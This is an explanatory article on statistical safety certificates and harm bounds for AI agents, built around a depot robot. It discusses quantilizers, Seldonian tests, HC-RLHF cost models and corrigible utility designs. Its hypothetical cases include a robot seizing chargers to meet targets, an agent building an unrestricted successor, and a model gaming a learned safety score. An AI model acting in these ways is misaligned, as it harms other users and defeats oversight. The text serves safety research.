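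The need for a margin leaves fewer policies to choose from, but a longer test reduces the margin and makes a moderate policy easier to certify. With 1,000 test shifts, a policy has to average about 0.94 for a certificate of 0.90. Queueing can't exceed 0.95, so almost all of the range from 0.94 to 1.00 requires takeovers. With 15,000 shifts, the margin is 0.01, and the engineers can choose policies that average as little as 0.91.

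### A bound for harms that nobody named

Quantilizers, which draw at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution D, come with a guarantee of their own. An action a inside the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it is in D, and the probability of an action outside it drops to zero. (If an action straddles the cutoff, only part of it counts.) So for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. Now let c(a) be any harm that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

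Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times the base's when q is 0.1 and at most 100 times when q is 0.01, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Jessica Taylor developed quantilizers.

The derivation does not depend on what c is, so the same factor of 10 applies to takeovers, blocked aisles, scratched goods and harms that nobody at the depot has thought of. If ordinary conduct blocks an aisle in 0.1% of shifts, the depot's quantilizer with q = 0.1, whose takeovers are limited to 20% of shifts, blocks an aisle in at most 1%.

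A statistical certificate has the opposite strengths. After 1,000 shifts without a takeover, it limits takeovers to 0.3% of shifts, far below 20%, but it does not limit blocked aisles. The quantilizer's bound needs no test shifts, but it depends on how often the harm occurs under the base distribution, and nobody has measured that rate for a harm nobody has thought of. The depot can still use past shifts to bound all disasters together. If people worked 1,000 independent ordinary shifts without anything anyone would call a disaster, then with 95% confidence, disasters of any kind occur in at most 0.3% of ordinary shifts and at most 3% of the quantilizer's. This bound misses harms that remain invisible afterward.

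This works because the limit applies to every single action. Divergence from a default policy is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare event becomes much more likely. A robot with a divergence of 0.71, the same as the robot that always queues and works at full speed, could cause an event in 7% of its shifts that ordinary conduct causes in one in a million shifts. A quantilizer with a q of 0.5 has a divergence of at most 0.69 and causes that event in at most two in a million shifts.

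Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected return among all strategies that keep every action to at most 1/q times its base probability. A strategy that exceeds this limit for some action has a weaker guarantee, since all the unknown harm might come from that action. *When to use quantilization* adds that agents which maximize a mixture of reward and closeness to the base tend to settle on one action. If the base takes that action once in 10,000 shifts, the harm may be 10,000 times the base's. *Explained simply*, a discussion of quantilizers, treats the optimality theorem as the important part of Taylor's work for situations where a safe policy is easy to specify but the possible harm is not.

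The bound also addresses the worry that a satisficer might hand its work to a maximizer. If staff install a maximizing planner in one of every 10,000 ordinary shifts, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 does so in at most one of every 1,000, however well the planner would perform.

A quantilizer can also be combined with a safety test. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 proposes policies, and half of them pass the test. Each released policy is then at most 20 times as likely as in the base distribution, so expected harm is at most 20 times the base's. This gives the depot a certificate on the return and a weak limit on other expected harm.

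Both factors average over the random draw. A quantilizer that draws a new plan every morning spreads its takeovers of the chargers over the year. If the engineers instead draw one policy and keep it, the depot may have a 20% chance of getting a robot that takes over the chargers every day.

### Where the quantilizer's bound fails

A quantilizer's guarantee requires harm to be non-negative. Suppose staff do useful but unrecorded maintenance in 90% of shifts, for a gain of 1 per shift, and skip it in the other 10%, for a loss of 9. The average is zero, so ordinary conduct looks harmless. But skipping maintenance leaves time for more orders, and the top 10% of shifts by orders are exactly the ones without maintenance. A quantilizer that copies those shifts loses 9 every time.

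*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out the general case. If unrecorded benefits can be worth up to c, the guarantee gets worse by (1 − q)c/q, which is the 9 in this example. If benefits have no upper limit but losses do, either maximizing the score or imitating the base distribution has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes this last case as the realistic one for fully general, autonomous tasks, because their effects can spread so far.

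Long tasks cause a different problem, because the factors multiply across decisions. A robot that quantilizes two successive decisions with a q of 0.1 can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely, and over ten decisions the factor can reach ten billion. If the robot makes one decision per order, it would need a q of about 0.989 for each decision to keep the factor at 10 over a shift of 200 orders. It would then reject only the worst 1.1% of actions each time and hardly improve on the base.

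Quantilizing plans for the whole shift keeps the factor at 10, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions, which is one reason SatisfIA prefers algorithms that decide step by step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time method for choosing whole policies. It replaces the unknown harm with an unknown penalty in the reward, which essentially generalizes the assumption that the harms in repeated tasks are independent.

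Harms that depend on several shifts violate that assumption. Suppose three takeovers in a row ruin the other machines' batteries. If takeovers are independent from day to day, ordinary ones occur on all of any three given days with a probability of 8 in a million. A quantilizer that takes over in 20% of shifts does so on all three days with a probability of 0.8%, which is 1,000 times as high. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

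### Replies from both sides

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't address undesirable behavior "that the user never considered". But users can choose to constrain any behavior they can recognize in a record, for instance by scoring an episode −1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't, without knowing how often any policy produces it. The depot can constrain takeovers, blocked aisles and anything else it logs. If the constraints cover all the important harms, maximizing within them is much less worrying.

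But the protection depends on the exact definition. Thomas and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether students' grade point averages would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Their own algorithm satisfied each definition it was given. Two existing algorithms designed specifically for fairness were each unfair under at least one of the five.

Proponents of aspiration methods have to explain why a random choice among acceptable plans should be safe. In the two-step model, three of the four fixed plans reach 0.90, and two of those three take over the chargers, so picking one of these three at random leads to a takeover 67% of the time. Jobst Heitzig, who leads SatisfIA, grants that unsafe ways of meeting a target may be too common for a random choice to avoid. He therefore wants to use explicit safety criteria to select the plans. He also expects that any combination of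 such criteria may leave something out, so he thinks the agent should keep choosing partly at random.

Both sides therefore need some information about harm. A Seldonian algorithm uses the user's list, SatisfIA uses generic measures such as disordering potential, and a quantilizer uses the record of what people ordinarily do. For the depot, the user's list is the easiest of these to certify, but only the record of ordinary conduct also covers harms nobody listed, such as scratched goods.

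### What has been tested

The evidence for aspiration methods is mostly mathematical. Dima and colleagues prove that their agent meets its aspiration, but they only suggest the safety criteria and don't measure whether agents that use them do less harm. Their experiments concern computing time. In randomly generated decision trees with two actions per step, the number of policies the algorithm had to compute before it could start grew roughly in proportion to the number of metrics. They also mention preliminary results suggesting that a learning agent without a given model can meet an aspiration for a single metric.

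SatisfIA describes simulations in small test worlds such as AI safety gridworlds. Heitzig (2024) has collected the project's posts since March 2024 in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*. They document ongoing work, which the opening post calls exploratory, without clear conclusions so far. None of this shows how the criteria would perform in a real depot or with a neural network in place of a complete list of states.

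Carey gave quantilizers a somewhat harder test, using three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. A car had to reach a finish line but was scored on how far right it was, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, and in a pinball game the designer disliked a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction of 901, 3,835 and 380 human demonstrations respectively.

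In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the score got a high score but a poor true result, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizer with a q of 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, where too little data was probably a difficulty, since the top hundredth of 380 games is about four games. The trained networks also only approximate a quantilizer, so they may exceed the factor of 1/q.

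Thomas and colleagues have the broadest evidence, including records of 43,303 Brazilian students and the diabetes simulation. Their experiments tested named constraints, the part of the problem that statistical methods handle best.

### A guarantee about first occurrences

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026), a theoretical paper, takes another approach to unnamed harms. It describes an agent that maximizes expected reward almost all the time. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After long experience of good rewards, by its own beliefs it has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose.

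When the agent's expected future reward drops to −1 or below, a mentor (a human operator or a trusted program) takes control. Mentors also take control at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually roughly matches or outperforms its best mentor, except in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero.

The safety result concerns any event E that a program can recognize. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. If

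L ≥ 2^( K(E) + C )

for a certain constant C, the maximizing part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has caused it. One value of L covers all sufficiently simple events at once, whether or not anyone has listed them. In the depot, the mentors might be staff who steer the robot by remote control. If they never dock it at another machine's charging point, and a short enough program can recognize such docking, the robot will never start doing it on its own.

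The guarantee here is "never", compared with "at most ten times as often" for the quantilizer and "at most 0.3%, for takeovers" for the certificate. But it weakens once the mentors take over the chargers themselves. If L is 1,000 times as large as the formula requires, the robot can't cause any of the first 36 takeovers. Staff who take over the chargers in 2% of the shifts they steer will have caused 36 takeovers after about 1,800 such shifts, and the guarantee then ends, whereas the quantilizer's 20% limit continues to apply.

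A larger L makes the agent more cautious and slower to learn. Recognizing an event that takes ten more bits to describe requires an L about 1,000 times as large. Parts of the bound on lost reward grow with L² or faster, so they increase by a factor of a million or more. The agent also avoids new things that would be beneficial, such as a better route that no mentor has tried. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor may be unable to stop this.

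They report no experiments, and no computer can run the agent exactly, because that would mean considering infinitely many programs. They hope neural networks can approximate it. The proof doesn't cover such an approximation, so a depot would have to test it as it would any other robot.

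## Writing a certificate that covers more than return

A depot manager who worries about injuries and takeovers as well as late orders can cover all three in one certificate. Each clause needs its own measure and its own share of the permitted error.

### The procedure

1. Name the harms, and define each one precisely enough that two inspectors would judge the same shift alike.
2. Choose a measure for each harm, and keep its record where the agent can't change it.
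3. Decide whether to limit the measure's average or how often single episodes go wrong.
4. Divide the permitted error probability among the clauses.
5. Fix the test plan in advance: the policy, the limits, the number of episodes and how to draw them, the inequality, and the treatment of interrupted or faulty episodes.
6. Test once.
7. State what remains uncovered.

The depot writes four clauses. The first requires the average share of orders on time to be at least 0.85. The second caps that average at 0.95, the most that ordinary work can reach, because a higher average would require takeovers. The third requires disasters, which the manager defines as a fire or an injury that needs treatment, to occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 shifts. The fourth requires the average side-effect score to be at most 0.10. The charging points log this score, which is the share of their planned charging time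 that the other machines lose in a shift.

The manager limits the average of this score because an hour of lost charging is about equally bad in any shift. The manager limits how often disasters happen because even one is serious.

With a total error probability of 5%, each clause gets 1.25%. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of shifts for a margin of 0.04 on an average:

n = ln(1/0.0125) / (2 × 0.04²) ≈ 1,370

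The disaster clause needs about 4,380 shifts without a disaster (ln(0.0125)/ln(0.999)). All the clauses can use the same shifts, so the whole test takes 4,380, and the margin on the averages shrinks to 0.022.

| Clause | Shifts needed | Result that passes after 4,380 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Average return at least 0.85 | 1,370 (margin 0.04) | Average of 0.873 or more |
| Average return at most 0.95 | 1,370 (margin 0.04) | Average of 0.927 or less |
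| Disasters in fewer than 1 in 1,000 shifts | 4,380 | No disaster |
| Average side-effect score at most 0.10 | 1,370 (margin 0.04) | Average of 0.077 or less |

One robot working one shift a day would need twelve years for this test. Ten robots would need 438 days, provided their shifts are independent. Even a robot with a true disaster rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 35% chance of failing the test. If the plan allows one disaster from the start, that chance falls to 13%, but the test then takes about 6,400 shifts.

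The robot that takes over the chargers every morning and then works slowly has an average return of 0.90, so it passes both return clauses. If each takeover deprives the other machines of 60% of their charging time, it fails the side-effect clause, which limits the average loss to 0.10. But a robot that takes over the chargers only occasionally may pass. If the other machines lose 2% of their charging time in shifts without a takeover, the robot can take over in about 14% of shifts and stay within the limit.

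A manager who finds that unacceptable can add a fifth clause that limits takeovers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 shifts. Each clause is then allowed a 1% chance of error, and the test grows from 4,380 to about 4,600 shifts. A hundred such clauses would need about 7,600. Covering another harm therefore adds few shifts to the test if someone can record that harm, although a good robot has to pass every clause.

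### The union bound

Write E₁ for the event that the test produces a false bound for the first clause, and so on. Then

Pr( E₁ or E₂ or E₃ or E₄ ) ≤ Pr(E₁) + Pr(E₂) + Pr(E₃) + Pr(E₄)

This is the union bound. The right side is never too small, but it can be too large because it counts a batch of shifts twice if that batch produces false bounds on two clauses. If each clause's bound has a 1.25% chance of being false, the chance that any of the four is false is at most 5%. At 5% per clause, it could be as high as 20%. The inequality doesn't require the errors to be independent, which matters here because all four clauses use the same shifts. If the errors were independent, the chance at 1.25% per clause would be 4.9%, only slightly below the 5% limit.

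The shares don't have to be equal. Thomas and colleagues let the user set a separate error probability for each constraint. If the depot gives the disaster clause 3.5% and the others 0.5% each, the test needs only about 3,350 shifts, but the margin on the averages grows to 0.028.

A pass-or-fail certificate, which states only that the robot meets all four limits the tester fixed beforehand, doesn't need the split. A robot that violates one of the limits can get the certificate only by passing that clause's test through luck. Testing each clause at 5% keeps the chance of this to at most 5%, however many clauses there are, and the disaster clause then needs only 2,995 shifts. The depot splits the 5% because it wants to publish the bounds it computed and to be able to certify the remaining clauses if one fails.

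### When no robot can pass

The manager might prefer the narrower range of 0.88 to 0.92 for the average return. To pass after 4,380 shifts, a robot would then have to average at least 0.903 and at most 0.897, which is impossible. With about 5,500 shifts, only a robot that averaged almost exactly 0.90 would pass. For sample averages from 0.89 to 0.91 to pass, the depot needs about 21,900 shifts.

Clauses can also conflict, and testing cannot resolve the conflict. Suppose the manager asks for an average return of at least 0.97 and takeovers in at most 10% of shifts. A robot could meet either demand alone, but the highest possible average return with takeovers in 10% of shifts is 0.955.

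Anyone with a model can find such conflicts before the test. Dima and colleagues prove that the achievable combinations of averages form the smallest convex shape that contains the results of the fixed plans. The depot's two-step model has four fixed plans, so the shape is a parallelogram, and the manager's demands lie outside it. In a larger model there are too many plans to list, but one suitable weighted sum is enough to prove a conflict. For the depot, one such sum is the return minus 0.05 times the share of shifts with a takeover. No plan scores above 0.95 on it, but the manager's demands together require at least 0.965.

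Without a model, conflicts are harder to recognize, because a Seldonian algorithm's "no solution found" can also mean that it had too little data.

The test also doesn't repair a policy that fails it. If a vendor's robot fails, the depot can reject it or ask for another. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) distinguishes certifying a policy from regulating one, and points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a policy that someone else has trained.

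### Testing until something passes

A depot that doesn't know how many attempts it will make can't divide the 5% equally, but it can give 2.5% to the first attempt, 1.25% to the second, and half the previous share to each one after that. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts it makes. With four clauses, the first attempt needs about 5,070 shifts without a disaster, and each later attempt needs about 690 more than the one before.

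This works only if the depot counts every attempt. A vendor who tests ten robots privately and submits the best result has used ten attempts, even if the buyer sees only one. The buyer can prevent this by running the test itself or by requiring vendors to register each test before it starts.

### A safety constraint on a learned score

A measure can also miss the harm, and this is the hardest failure to notice because all the bounds can still be correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adapts the Seldonian approach to language models in a method called HC-RLHF. The method faces this problem because its safety constraint uses a score that a second model learned from people's judgments.

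Developers often tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. HC-RLHF uses separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. The first kind trains a reward model and the second a cost model, C. The cost model predicts that people will find answer y more harmful than answer y′ with probability

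σ( C(x, y) − C(x, y′) )

where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability.

The language model is then trained to maximize the reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, under the constraint

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the permitted average cost. The term with K is deliberately pessimistic, so that the candidate has a good chance of passing the final test. That test uses 4,000 prompts held back from training. A t-test gives a 90% upper bound on the average cost, and the algorithm releases the model only if this bound is low enough. (As printed, the algorithm compares the bound with zero whatever τ is, so the proof works only for a τ of zero.)

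In 30 trials with the smallest of three small language models tested, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost was above zero. If the trials were independent, this would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 9.5%, just under the 10% that the method allows. But the trials resampled the same data, so they weren't independent. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe ones.

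They also compared it with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a similar constraint but neither the pessimistic term nor the test. In single runs with five thresholds from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. For one of the larger models, GPT-4o mini then compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

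The judge's ratings matter because the same cost model supplies the training constraint, the safety test and the check on the failure rate. The method guarantees a low average score from this model on prompts like those in the test. If the cost model fails to detect a kind of harm, the language model can cause that harm in every answer and still pass the safety test.

Another difficulty is that nothing in the formula for training the cost model makes zero the border between harmful and harmless. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave the fit to people's judgments unchanged but could make a passing language model fail.

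Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found errors in the cost model of Safe RLHF, which also learns from comparisons. The model rated a refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained the words "dangerous and unethical". They report that harmful answers without such keywords can pass. The model is also trained on labels that mark single answers as safe or unsafe, but the comparisons can outweigh these labels because there are more of them. Five answers, for example, yield ten comparisons but only five labels. HC-RLHF leaves out the training terms that use these labels.

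Pandit and colleagues advocate a rival method that trains its cost model on labels alone. The model agrees with people about 92% of the time. That may be good enough for training, but a measure that is wrong in about 8% of cases can't by itself certify a harm rate below 1 in 1,000.

A second weakness of limiting average cost is that very safe answers can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training with Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of costs. It aims for a new model that, for every cost level, exceeds that level no more often than a reference model does. This prevents safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, but it still relies on a learned cost.

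A certificate for a language model would be stronger if people read the test answers. If they read all 4,000 and found none harmful, the tester could say with 90% confidence that at most about 1 in 1,700 answers is harmful by their standard. The readers might miss some harms too, but the language model wouldn't have been trained against the judgments used to certify it.

### Ranking safety above the task

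The clauses so far test a finished agent. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds similar clauses into the agent's goal. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's agent maximizes

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

where the weights α decrease from first to last. U₁ rewards waiting for a person's approval, U₂ keeping the off switch usable, U₃ telling the truth, and U₄ having little impact, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation. The task comes last, as U₅. Nayebi sets the gaps between the weights so that success at the task can't make up for acting without approval, lying or causing an avoidable impact.

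A perfect maximizer of this sum, facing a single decision, always asks first and tells the truth. For an imperfect one, suppose it acts without approval with probability P. Replacing those actions with requests for approval would raise its utility by at least P × Δ₁, where Δ₁ is a safety margin that depends on the weights. An agent whose plan is within ε of the best one can't be missing a larger gain than ε, so P is at most ε/Δ₁. The same argument limits lies and high-impact actions, and the union bound combines the three:

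Pr( failure ) ≤ ε × ( 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃ )

In Nayebi's version, ε is the planning error plus four times the largest error in the learned utility.

For example, let the weights be 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1, let the task utility lie between −1 and 1, and let every avoidable impact get the full penalty of −1. The three margins are then 3, 3 and 1, and the sum in brackets is 5/3. ε has to be below 0.03 to keep the failure probability below 5%, and below 0.0006 to keep it below 1 in 1,000.

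A tester would struggle to verify that these errors are small. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the error in every possible situation, and the average can be small even if the error is large in a rare situation. The theorem also defines the planning error relative to the true utility, which includes the true safety objectives, so assuming that this error is small already assumes that the agent mostly behaves safely.

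A separate result, that the agent does people more good than harm, holds only if a vigilant person switches it off whenever going ahead looks worse than stopping. Vigilance is necessary because, as Nayebi shows, an agent that always asks for permission can still do harm if the person always says yes.

With a series of decisions, the guarantee becomes much weaker. Every safety margin then has to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and S is the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by the largest possible task utility. The third margin is smaller than α₄, which is less than a quarter of S because the three weights above it are larger. So γ has to be below 1/9, unless the designer clips the rewards. (Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3, but reaches it by raising α₄ without raising the larger weights.)

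The bound on failure also grows by a factor of 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per decision. Even at a γ of 1/9, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten decisions, and a depot shift has 200 orders. A second bound concerns a meter of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. Over ten decisions, it guarantees only that the chance of the meter passing 0.9 is at most 96%.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave, and therefore proposes checking a limited number of steps by repeated simulation. But the check accepts an agent if the estimated share of bad runs is below a quarter, so it would usually pass one that misbehaves in one run in ten. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 still takes thousands of runs, as it does for the disaster clause.

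The proposal supplements a bound on return by limiting conduct directly and by keeping good work on the task from offsetting a safety violation, as it can under a single combined score. Nayebi reports no experiments, so the depot can't assume that a trained robot would respect the ranking, but it can count the failures the ranking is meant to prevent. A fifth clause could limit the share of shifts with an unapproved action, a false report or a large side effect, and testing it requires no assumption about how well the robot plans.

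### A model certificate

Suppose the depot robot completes its 4,380 shifts with an average return of 0.90 and no disaster, and the other machines lose 2% of their charging time on average. The bounds on expected return are 0.877 and 0.923, and the upper bound on lost charging time is 0.043. The tester rounds them outward and writes:

> This certificate covers robot type A, running software version 7 with fixed settings. It was tested once, under a plan fixed in advance, on 4,380 independent shifts of ordinary work at this depot. With 95% confidence, all of the following hold for shifts like those tested:
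>
> - On average, the robot fills between 87% and 93% of orders on time.
> - At most 1 shift in 1,000 involves a fire or an injury that needs treatment.
> - On average, the other machines lose at most 5% of their planned charging time.
>
> Single shifts can be much worse than these averages. The test did not cover other software, changed conditions, harms not listed here, or anything the robot could have done during the test but didn't.
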